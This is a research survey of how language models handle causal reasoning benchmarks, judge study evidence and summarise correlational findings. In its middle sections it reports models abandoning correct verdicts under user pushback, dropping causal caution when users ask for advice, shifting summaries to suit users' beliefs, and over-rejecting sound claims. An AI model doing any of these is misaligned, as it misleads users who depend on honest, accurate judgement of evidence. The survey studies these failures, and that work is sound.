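There is strong evidence that the benchmark contains shortcuts, but it is less clear that the leading models depend on them. On one type of counterfactual question, where the story's rules fix the outcome, the random forest scored 49%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%. Reasoning also added 13 points to GPT-5.5's overall score, which is hard to explain if the model was mainly recognising familiar templates. Even without the necessary numbers, a model can beat chance on yes-or-no questions by using common sense about the story.

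Clarke and colleagues also report that leading models scored between 49% and 52% on a similar benchmark, CounterBench. They take this as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't transfer. CounterBench questions use made-up words and chains of rules, such as "X causes V1, V1 causes V2", and models must say whether the last event would still happen if the first did not. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-4o scored 53% with an ordinary prompt, 76% with one that laid out the steps of a causal analysis, and 89% with one that also included worked examples and a final check.

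GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50%, but it is unlikely to be so much worse at this task than GPT-4o. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and the rules don't specify whether V1 could happen without X, so a model may need examples to learn how to interpret them. The two doctoral students who scored 98% on a sample of the questions saw guidelines and practice examples first. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench, so some of the same shortcuts seem to work on both benchmarks. If the leading models had relied on those particular shortcuts, they should have done well on both.

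Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping a generator and its questions private, or always comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the public data. *CausalFlip* (2026) instead pairs similarly worded questions that have different answers. It puts one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so a model that relies on similar wording will get the test question wrong.

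### The "causal parrots" dispute

One side of a wider dispute takes its name from *Causal Parrots* (2023), in which Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue that a language model that correctly says smoking causes cancer is repeating a causal fact from its training text rather than inferring it. If they are right, models should do well on familiar causes and badly when given only correlations, as the models of 2023 did on Corr2Cause.

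One reply is that recalled knowledge is useful. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues point out that language models can use the meaning of variable names, which standard statistical methods ignore. In the second three-variable case, the correlations fit three possible graphs, and choosing among them requires this kind of outside knowledge. Someone who knows that strokes make exercise harder, or that exercisers like coffee, can infer more than the correlations alone support.

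Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, gave models the names and descriptions of eight variables from a well-known medical example, including smoking and breathlessness, but no data. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 recovered the causal graph almost perfectly. They can't have inferred it from correlations, because they were given none. The example has been in textbooks for decades, and the fullest descriptions contained hints about the structure, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would do with unfamiliar variables. Weaker models tended to claim too many causal links, such as a direct arrow from smoking to breathlessness that skipped the diseases in between.

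Reasoning models support a different reply to the parrot view, which is that some models can also do the inference. The variables in Corr2Cause are letters that stand for nothing, so o3-mini's results can't come from recalled facts about them. Even if the model is following a procedure it was given, as a defender of the parrot view could say, applying it correctly to a new list of independencies takes more than recitation. A statistician would solve the problem the same way.

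Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, found another case of a model not simply imitating people. When two independent causes share an effect, learning about one cause without observing the effect shouldn't change our estimate of the other. People often change their estimate anyway, and so did a smaller model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, but OpenAI's o3 did not. If o3 were only imitating how people usually reason about causes, it should have made the same mistake.

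Language models therefore probably do more than recite causal facts. But they often can recite them, so a correct answer about familiar variables doesn't show whether the model recalled it or worked it out. Gathering causal evidence may also be harder for models than reasoning from a list. In the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), language models had to choose which experiments to run on an unknown system. The best model scored 31.7% for finding the right causal arrows, compared with 42.7% for a method based on the PC algorithm and 23.6% for random choices. Like the weaker models in the study by Patel and colleagues, the language models claimed too many links.

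### Why these skills don't carry over to a medical abstract

A Corr2Cause item lists every correlation and independence among its variables, and all of them hold exactly, whereas a medical abstract usually reports one or two estimates from a limited sample. A finding that coffee and stroke were "not significantly associated" may only mean that the study was too small to detect a link. A model that treated this finding as proof of independence would rule out a link that might be real, and every later step in its reasoning would depend on that mistake.

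Corr2Cause's assumption of a closed system, with no unmeasured confounders, is an even bigger simplification, because no observational study can rule them out from the start. Without this assumption, the inference fails even in the first three-variable case. One hidden factor could produce the correlation between A and B, and another the correlation between B and C. A and C would then be independent even though neither causes B. Jin and colleagues list hidden confounders as a direction for future versions.

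The benchmark also omits the information that readers of research rely on most, such as randomisation, dates and dropouts. A model could therefore score perfectly without knowing why a trial is better evidence than a survey. Conversely, an epidemiologist could be very good at spotting a badly chosen control group and still struggle to sort out six lettered variables.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) objects that benchmarks like CLadder provide all the information needed for an answer, so they can't show whether a model would hold back when the evidence is insufficient. The objection fits CLadder better than Corr2Cause, where many hypotheses are invalid because the evidence doesn't settle them. But Corr2Cause also uses the label "invalid" for hypotheses that the evidence refutes. In the first three-variable case, "A and C have a common cause" is false in the only possible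 graph. In the second, "A causes B" may well be true. A model that wrongly treats the second claim as disproved still gets both right by answering "invalid".

"This study doesn't show that the drug works" and "this study shows that the drug doesn't work" lead readers to different decisions. To test whether a model can tell them apart, a benchmark needs descriptions of realistic studies, including their designs and flaws, and answers that distinguish an open question from a refuted claim.

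## Tests of whether models can judge what a study's evidence supports

To test whether a model can judge if a study supports a claim, researchers must describe the study to the model and include both supported and unsupported claims. Published tests vary widely on both points, so similar scores can mean very different things.

### Sound designs and traps

Geng and colleagues built the broadest test, CausalT5k, which has 5,147 cases from ten fields, including medicine, economics and sport. Each case contains a short scenario, a causal claim, the correct verdict and the reason for it. Contributors wrote the first 920 or so, language models generated variations, and a core team of 40 people reviewed the results.

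The sound claims come from eight kinds of study, such as randomised trials, lotteries and regression discontinuity. The unsound ones each contain one of ten traps, including confounding, reverse causation, survivorship bias (where only the successes remain to be counted) and regression to the mean (where extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, even without any intervention).

In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. Under the benchmark's rule, a good refusal must include a question about the missing comparison, such as whether anyone assigned the balls at random to equally skilled players.

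The table shows results for 100 of the simpler cases, half of them sound.

| Model | Sound claims accepted | Traps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% |

These traps were too easy to separate the models, since even GPT-3.5 rejected all of them. The models differed in how often they also rejected sound claims. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 30 of the 50 sound claims, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 20. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, links this to safety training, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

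Another set of 1,360 cases contained only unsound claims, which were more tempting to accept. GPT-3.5 accepted 17.3% of them, GPT-4 Turbo 12.5%, GPT-5.2 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.5%. Newer models mostly did better, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low rate could reflect either good judgement or the same tendency to reject claims that other Claude models showed when the claims were sound.

The evidence on needless hedging is less consistent. "It depends" is sometimes the right verdict on a counterfactual question, and Chang reports that GPT-5.2 gave it 92% of the time. Geng and colleagues report that 59.5% of GPT-5.2's counterfactual verdicts were correct and 15% were needless hedges. An "it depends" verdict is either correct or a needless hedge, so by their figures at most 74.5% of the verdicts could have been "it depends". The two papers therefore can't be describing the same set of responses.

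### From naming a flaw to rejecting the claim

Geng and colleagues measured the Detection–Correction Gap on 1,000 cases with traps. Five models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in 48% to 55% of all cases they named it and still gave a verdict that didn't fit. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw most often (91.2%), but it both named the flaw and gave a fitting verdict in only 41.7% of cases.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the previous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 1.5% of unsound claims in one set, but in 55.2% of the other set it failed to act on a flaw it had named. The difference looks too large to come from the choice of cases alone, so the scoring probably differs too. Models may really fail to act on flaws they have named, but how often they do so is uncertain.

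Chang used a second model, which doesn't know the right answer, to check whether the first model's verdict follows from its own reasoning. If the first model reasons that the severity of patients' illness confounds the result but gives the verdict "valid", the checker sends the answer back with a criticism. This improved GPT-5.2's verdicts on counterfactual questions. It wasn't enough for GPT-3.5, which often couldn't produce a consistent argument. The checker also accepts arguments that are consistent but wrong, so it can only help a model that already understands the problem.

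Models' caution about causal claims also depends on what the user asks for. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) on six business scenarios about adopting AI. Each scenario reported a correlation that couldn't support a causal claim. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of responses were cautious about causation when the request was for academic scrutiny, but only 7% to 18% were when it was for practical advice. Among the practical requests that asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one response in 200 was cautious.

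A follow-up prompt asking the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored caution in 71% to 100% of cases. So the models could identify the problem, but usually didn't mention it when the user wanted a plan. Since none of the scenarios had good evidence, the experiment didn't test whether the same prompt would also make models' answers too cautious about a sound trial.

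### Correct answers abandoned under pressure

Geng and colleagues also used 304 cases to measure how a model's answers changed when someone challenged its verdict. The table shows the results.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Correct answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 87% | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 85% | 13% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 62% | 38% | 33% |
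| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 27% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 82% | 21% | 76% | 5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially judged 294 cases correctly, then abandoned about 221 of those answers. It also corrected all ten of its mistakes, but that is weak evidence of insight, because when there are only two possible verdicts, switching always corrects a wrong one. The same applies to GPT-3.5, which finished with the highest score because it had more mistakes to reverse.

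Models' accuracy without pressure poorly predicted their accuracy under pressure. GPT-4 Turbo was ten points more accurate than GPT-5.2 without pressure but 23 points less accurate under it. Chang reports that, in the typical reversal, a model correctly rejects a claim and then endorses it, so a model that is too sceptical when left alone may become too credulous when a user objects.

Asking models to reconsider improved their answers in the business scenarios, where the request drew attention to causation and most first answers lacked caution. But it made answers worse here, where most first answers were right and the challenge gave no reason to change them.

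### Seeing an effect where the numbers show none

Before asking whether a study's design supports a causal claim, a reader should check that there is an association to explain. A simple measure is ΔP ("delta P"), the difference between the outcome rate with the supposed cause and the rate without it:

ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause).

Suppose 80 patients take a pill and 60 recover, while 20 patients don't take it and 15 recover. The recovery rate is 75% in both groups, so ΔP is 0. The pill can still look effective because 60 people took it and got better, and readers may easily forget to compare them with the other patients.

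ΔP measures association, so it can't establish causation by itself. In the invented coffee study, ΔP was −2.4 percentage points (2.8% minus 5.2%), even though coffee had no effect.

Psychologists study illusions of causality with the contingency judgment task, which uses lists of such cases. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adapted the task for three language models in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* They generated 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 patient records, all with a ΔP of 0, and asked the models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

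| Model | Average rating | Answered 0 | Saw at least some effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% | 79.5% |

The test is harsher than it looks because the models had to reply with only a number, which left no room to work out the two rates. Zero also meant "non-effective", which the records can't prove. With 80 treated and 20 untreated patients, the 95% margin of error around ΔP is about 21 points either way, so the pill could be moderately helpful or harmful. A better answer would be "no sign that it works, but too few patients to be sure", which the scale didn't allow. That might excuse a low rating, but not an average of 76.

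Carro and colleagues did not test people for comparison. They also included no treatments that worked, so a model that always answered 0 would have had a perfect score.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave models raw data. Their benchmark covers 15 statistical pitfalls, each with five simulated datasets of more than 500 rows. One pitfall is Simpson's paradox, where, for example, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. The questions come in five versions with progressively fewer hints. The easiest version names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

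The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 41% of the available marks when it read the data directly and 43% when it could write code to analyse them. Hints made a large difference.

| Model | Most hints, no code | No hints, no code | Most hints, code | No hints, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61% | 18% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 8% | 58% | 20% |

Using code raised GPT-4.1's score on confounding and selection bias from 17% to 47%, so some of the failures came from doing statistics on hundreds of rows without it. The drop without hints suggests that models often adjust for a confounder when told to, but don't check for one unprompted. But some of the drop may come from the marking. The easiest questions also spell out what a full answer should contain, so a model could lose marks on the hardest ones just by answering briefly. Du and colleagues based their marking schemes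 partly on ROBINS-I, a formal tool for rating the risk of bias in non-randomised studies, and had GPT-4o apply them. Its marks differed from those of three statistics PhD students by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

### Which question the evidence answers

Evidence can be good but address a different question from the one being asked. Suppose a study compares schools that adopted a teaching programme with schools that didn't. The comparison assumes that, without the programme, scores in both groups would have moved in parallel. The researchers find that sixth-grade maths scores moved in parallel in earlier years. This supports the assumption for sixth-grade maths but not for ninth-grade maths.

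Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, built 49 pairs of questions in which the evidence is repeated word for word and only the causal question changes. The model must decide whether the evidence favours the stated condition, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or concerns something else. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so a model can't score by merely reacting to favourable wording. Two human reviewers agreed on 95 of the 98 questions, which suggests the answers are clear to people with the right training.

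Kong and Li took the answer that Qwen2.5-7B gave the highest score as its choice, and the model got 4 of the 49 pairs right. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a question, and the classifier got 21 pairs right. The same method got 21 right with Qwen3-8B and 18 with Llama 3.1 8B.

The hidden state thus contains information that the model's answers don't reflect, much as the models in CausalT5k named flaws without acting on them. Part of the gain comes from training the classifier on 144 labelled examples. But a classifier trained on the same examples with only the model's scores for the four answers got just 8 pairs right. All three models are small, and the leading models of 2026 may do much better.

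### Weighing several results

Readers often have to combine many findings, some more relevant than others. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested whether models can do this with real biological data. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, perhaps on similar drugs or other cell lines, and estimates the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis.

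They scored these probabilities in two ways. The first was how often the model gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, where guessing would score 50%. The second was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), where lower is better. Half of the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would score 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that.

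A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score. If it gives a true hypothesis a probability of 30% and a false one 10%, its ranking is perfect, but its Brier score is (0.49 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.25. Similarly, the models distinguished better-supported hypotheses from worse-supported ones, but their probabilities were too low, and they gave low probabilities to too many hypotheses that turned out to be true.

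Some of that doubt may be reasonable, because Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half would be true, while the databases behind them are less balanced. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but worsened their ranking, so a mistaken starting point doesn't seem to be the whole problem.

The models also changed their probabilities more than individual results justified. An untrained open model, Qwen3-30B, made changes about eight times too large when it answered without reasoning first. The leading models' changes were also too large, but by a smaller factor. Showing a model one striking study at a time may therefore change its opinion too much.

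Training can reduce these problems. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with rewards for accurate probabilities, and the best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time. When tested on a field left out of training, a trained version still gave probabilities on about the right scale but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses.

Only part of this test concerns causation. Two of its three fields use experiments that change something in a cell. In the third, human genetics, a hypothesis counts as true if a gene variant is statistically associated with a trait strongly enough, so a model can predict the outcome correctly without knowing whether the variant causes the trait.

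### Choosing which evidence to gather

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that collect their own evidence. It put them in charge of simulated systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. An agent could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a repair. To pass, an agent had to recommend a repair that achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause mostly correctly.

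GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models each passed in fewer than 4%. If the explanations are ignored, GPT-6 Astra found a working repair 53% of the time. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them found one 51% of the time.

The agents failed at different stages. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control on its own in only 59% of its attempts. The two GPT-6 models did so in over 90%, but they often missed the right dose or a second control. Only about half of their attempts included an experiment with a working repair. Agents that tested a working repair nearly always recommended it. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems where two independent causes each explained part of the loss.

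Chen and colleagues also asked simpler yes-or-no questions that specified which causal effect to examine. With their best set-up, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of them correctly. This result and the effect of hints on the statistical pitfalls suggest that recent models are much better at making a comparison they are given than at working out which comparison to make.

### Could a model answer without reading the study?

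The table covers whether a model could pass each test using only what it learned about the topic in training, and whether it would lose marks for rejecting every causal claim.

| Test | Could background knowledge be enough? | Would rejecting everything cost marks? |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Sometimes. The scenarios contain the necessary facts, but many topics are familiar, and words such as "lottery" may give the design away. | Yes, in the set with sound claims |
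| *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* | Largely. A stock list of reasons to doubt correlations would go a long way. | No |
| Carro and colleagues | No. Some treatments are invented, and knowing that paracetamol works leads to the wrong answer. | No |
| Du and colleagues | Rarely. The data are simulated, and familiar names can mislead. | Yes, where the data contain a real effect |
| Kong and Li | No. Without the evidence, the classifier performed at about chance and got no pairs right. | Yes |
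| Igoe and colleagues | Partly. But models grew more confident in the right answer as they saw more results. | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, repair task | No. The software assigns causal roles to the controls at random. | Yes, because the agent must find a repair |
| Chen and colleagues, harder questions | Partly. Models that saw no data got 38% to 58% right. | Yes |
| *CausalFlip* | Yes. There is no study to read. | Yes |

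One question in *CausalFlip* is whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon or whether the monsoon increases both. A model can answer only from background knowledge of umbrellas and traffic, so the benchmark doesn't test how well models judge a study.

The one model tested, Llama-3.2-3B, was right 53% to 63% of the time before training, depending on the causal pattern. Training on answers alone barely changed its accuracy, but training on written explanations as well raised it to between 69% and 89%. The explanations may have leaked test answers, because each test question has a counterpart in the training set about the same events. For example, if the counterpart's explanation states that adjusting for the monsoon removes the link between umbrellas and traffic jams, it nearly reveals that the monsoon causes both.

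Models may also do well on tests built from published research because they remember that research from training. *InterveneBench* (2026) asks models to design studies of 744 real policy interventions, and warns that the models may remember the original studies. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) argues that models have memorised popular datasets for inferring causal graphs, and calls for tests based on papers published after a model's training.

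Background knowledge can also override the evidence. Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink's health effects, presenting each dataset under the names "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial regardless of its name or the data. Four combinations of name and data are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the results show why a test needs cases where the evidence contradicts background knowledge.

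## Experiments on how models summarise correlational findings

Researchers test whether a model preserves the strength of a claim by giving it a correlational finding, asking for a headline or summary, and coding how strong a claim it makes. In these experiments, how often models present a correlation as causal depends heavily on what the user asks for and how the source words its claim.

### Headlines for spurious correlations

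An early test, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, used 100 abstracts from Spurious Correlations, a website that collects strong correlations between unrelated things. One abstract connects the number of Will Smith films with electricity generation in Kosovo. The researchers told three models to act as journalists at a major US news outlet and write a "catchy and engaging" headline for each abstract. They then sorted the headlines by hand into the four levels of claim strength.

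GPT-4o mini framed the link as causal in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. When a second version of the prompt had the user wrongly say that the study had found a "causal relationship", all three models wrote more causal headlines. GPT-4o mini had the largest increase, a reported 17%. Even with the false claim, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote causal headlines less often than the other two had without it. The second prompt also made the user, rather than the model, the journalist, so the false claim may not explain the whole increase.

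Asking for a catchy headline probably raised all the rates. One of the paper's examples of a direct causal headline is "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", a pun that few readers would take literally. The prompts also wrongly described each study as a "scientific experiment", and a real experiment would have justified causal wording.

The odd subjects could have lowered the rate of exaggeration, because a model can easily tell that an absurd link isn't causal, or raised it, because a model may make a joke of the link. A finding about coffee and strokes has a plausible causal reading and doesn't invite jokes, so the 34% and 35% are poor estimates of how often the same models would exaggerate ordinary health research. Also, every link in the test was spurious, so a model could get a perfect score by writing "linked to" in every headline.

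### The wording of the source

Carro and colleagues later repeated the headline test with 1,000 abstracts from the same website. They added a second role, in which the model wrote as a senior researcher announcing the findings on a university website. The table shows how many headlines were causal, whether direct or conditional.

| Model | As a journalist | As a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
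| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

Carro and colleagues compare these rates with the 22% for human press releases, but that figure excludes conditional causal claims. They expected the researcher role to make the models more careful, and it did for two of the three.

Some of the abstracts used causal wording, and others included the disclaimer that correlation does not imply causation. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the journalist, 72% of its headlines were correlational for abstracts with causal wording, 84% for those with neither cue, and 86% for those with the disclaimer. Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote fewer correlational headlines for abstracts with causal wording when it played the researcher (62%, down from 73%). Neither cue had much effect on GPT-4o mini, which wrote causal headlines slightly more often for abstracts with the disclaimer than for those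 with causal wording.

The headline rates don't separate faithfulness to the text from faithfulness to the evidence, because Carro and colleagues count a causal headline as a causal illusion even if it only repeats the abstract's causal wording. A model that simply followed the abstract's wording should write more causal headlines when that wording is causal, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. GPT-4o mini's headlines were a weaker guide to what the abstract had claimed.

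The disclaimer made almost no difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already wrote mostly correlational headlines. Carro and colleagues didn't add or remove cues at random, so abstracts with and without cues may have differed in other ways.

### Summaries of social science papers

A 2026 University of Pennsylvania study led by Calvin Isch and Timothy Dörr analysed 194,631 published cross-sectional articles from the social sciences. A cross-sectional study measures everything at one point in time, so it often can't even show which of two things came first. On average, 46% of the articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts, according to *Narrative License*, a university page about the group's work. The share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

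Nobody could label that many articles by hand, so the team used language models, which make mistakes. Mistakes at a constant rate can't create a rise like this one, however. They make it look smaller:

observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change.

If the labelling had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 throughout, the observed rise of 40 points would mean a true rise of 50 points, from 12.5% to 62.5%. The labelling could exaggerate the trend only if its error rates changed over the period, for instance if newer papers used phrases that the models misread more often.

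The team also ran experiments in which readers were more likely to believe a finding was causal when the abstract used causal phrasing. The effect weakened when the abstract clearly labelled the study design and kept to explicitly associational language.

The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* reports that the prompt made a large difference to how models summarised correlational findings. When asked to simplify the research or explain its practical implications, models often made the findings sound even more causal. Under certain other prompts, the summaries overstated causality less often than the papers' own abstracts did.

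Two things may explain why those two requests have this effect. Simple English tends to use short active verbs, and "lowers" is shorter than "is associated with a lower". Practical implications, like the advice in research abstracts, usually depend on causation, so a model that has to supply one may treat a correlation as an effect.

Models show a similar pattern when giving advice, which is a different task from summarising. In the business scenarios of *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, models were almost never cautious when the user wanted a recommendation or a rationale. But 34 of 40 responses were cautious in a scenario where the user asked "How should we judge this?" There was only one scenario of that kind, so its subject may explain part of the difference.

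When an abstract overstates causation, a summary that makes a weaker causal claim fits the evidence better, but a checker that compares the summary with the abstract would mark it as an error. This conflict could arise for nearly half of the abstracts in this set of papers.

The Pennsylvania group also reports that models can shift their summaries to suit the user's attitudes and beliefs, so two people who ask about the same paper could receive claims of different strength. In the main experiment, this effect appeared when the user stated a false belief outright.

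### Broader claims and stronger claims

Medical summaries have had the closest study, but mostly for a different fault. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for *overgeneralisation*, where a summary applies a finding more broadly than its source does. They coded three changes:

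- from a limited group, such as the patients in the trial, to a whole category, such as patients in general
- from the past tense, which describes what happened in the study, to the present tense, which suggests that it happens generally
- from a description of the result to a recommendation

Overgeneralisation broadens who or what a claim covers, while causal exaggeration presents a correlation as a cause. A summary can make either error without the other, as these retellings of "Coffee drinkers in the study had fewer strokes" show.

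| Summary | Broader? | Stronger? |
|---|---|---|
| "Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes." | Yes | No |
| "In the study, coffee prevented strokes." | No | Yes |
| "Coffee prevents strokes." | Yes | Yes |
| "People should drink coffee to avoid strokes." | Yes | Yes |

The paper's examples include both kinds of change. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with less cancer. That claim is broader but still correlational. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".

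Peters and Chin-Yee list the ChatGPT-4o sentence as a change of tense, but it is also a clear causal exaggeration. Their scheme has no category for causal exaggeration, so their totals include an unknown number of such cases. Recommendations, the category closest to a causal claim, were rare. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised the 200 abstracts with a simple prompt, it turned a description into a recommendation in 2.5% of cases, changed past tense to present in 20.5%, and generalised from a limited group to a whole category in 25.5%.

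Across all models, the odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were about twice those for the original abstract. The odds were about 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B and 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o, but none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, so a university press office might have set a lower standard.

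### Asking for accuracy or for caution

Peters and Chin-Yee tried three prompts. One simply asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Such a conclusion appeared in 20% of the abstracts themselves.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
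|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet overgeneralised more when asked for accuracy. Overall, the accuracy request had an odds ratio of 1.90 compared with the simple request, which means that it less than doubled the share of generalised summaries. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance, for example, has odds of 1, and multiplying those odds by 1.90 gives a chance of 1.90 ÷ 2.90, or about 66%.

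The estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.26, and its p-value of 0.02 is only just below the threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee had set. The results also differ widely between models. Based on the table, the odds ratio is about 1.3 for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly 8 for DeepSeek, but 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, although they haven't tested this. A more mundane possible explanation is that the prompt changed the length of the summaries. A summary counted as generalised if it contained at least one generalised sentence, so longer summaries had more chances to include one.

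Another possibility is that the word "inaccuracies" doesn't cover leaving out the limits on a claim. Someone checking a summary for accuracy would look for wrong numbers, drug names and outcomes. If a trial found aspirin less effective than enoxaparin in patients having hip or knee replacements, the summary "Aspirin is less effective than enoxaparin" would pass that check, even though it omits which patients were studied. The request gives the model no reason to keep such limits, and may encourage it to sound definite.

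Belem and colleagues tested more specific instructions, although they measured certainty, which only partly overlaps with claim strength. They asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news, and added three instructions one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the certainty. The first two instructions reduced the number of changes, but most of the remaining changes still increased certainty. The third removed most of this bias towards greater certainty. With all three instructions, certainty still changed in about 40% of the rewrites, with increases and decreases roughly balanced among the paraphrases.

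An average error rate can hide a trade-off between exaggerating and weakening findings. Suppose a model summarises 50 correlational findings and 50 causal findings from good trials. With a plain prompt, it exaggerates 15 of the correlational findings and weakens 2 of the causal ones. When told to be cautious, it exaggerates 3 and weakens 14. It makes 17 mistakes either way, but with the cautious prompt most of them are real effects described with phrases like "is associated with".

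Telling a model to "be cautious" therefore weakens every claim, whatever the source says. This helps if the sources are all surveys but does harm if they include trials. Neither the headline experiments nor the Pennsylvania collection, which contains only cross-sectional studies, can reveal that harm. Telling the model to make each claim as strong as the source does is closer to what a summary needs, but only a test with both correlational and causal findings would show how well this works.

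The evidence on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, is contradictory. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased changes in certainty for all five models, mostly towards greater certainty. The two teams used different models and measured different faults, so neither result supports a general rule.

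### Favourable wording in trial abstracts

A summary can also mislead because its source is misleading. Medical researchers use the word *spin* for reporting that makes results look better than they are. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) lists unjustified causal language as one form of spin and cites manual audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

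Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how spin affects 22 language models. They used 30 abstracts of randomised cancer trials, all worded favourably even though the treatment showed no significant benefit on the main outcome. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A".

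In one of the trials, the cancer progressed at an 8% lower rate with treatment A than with the comparison treatment, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective", with some results slightly in its favour. The neutral version concluded that it "was not more effective".

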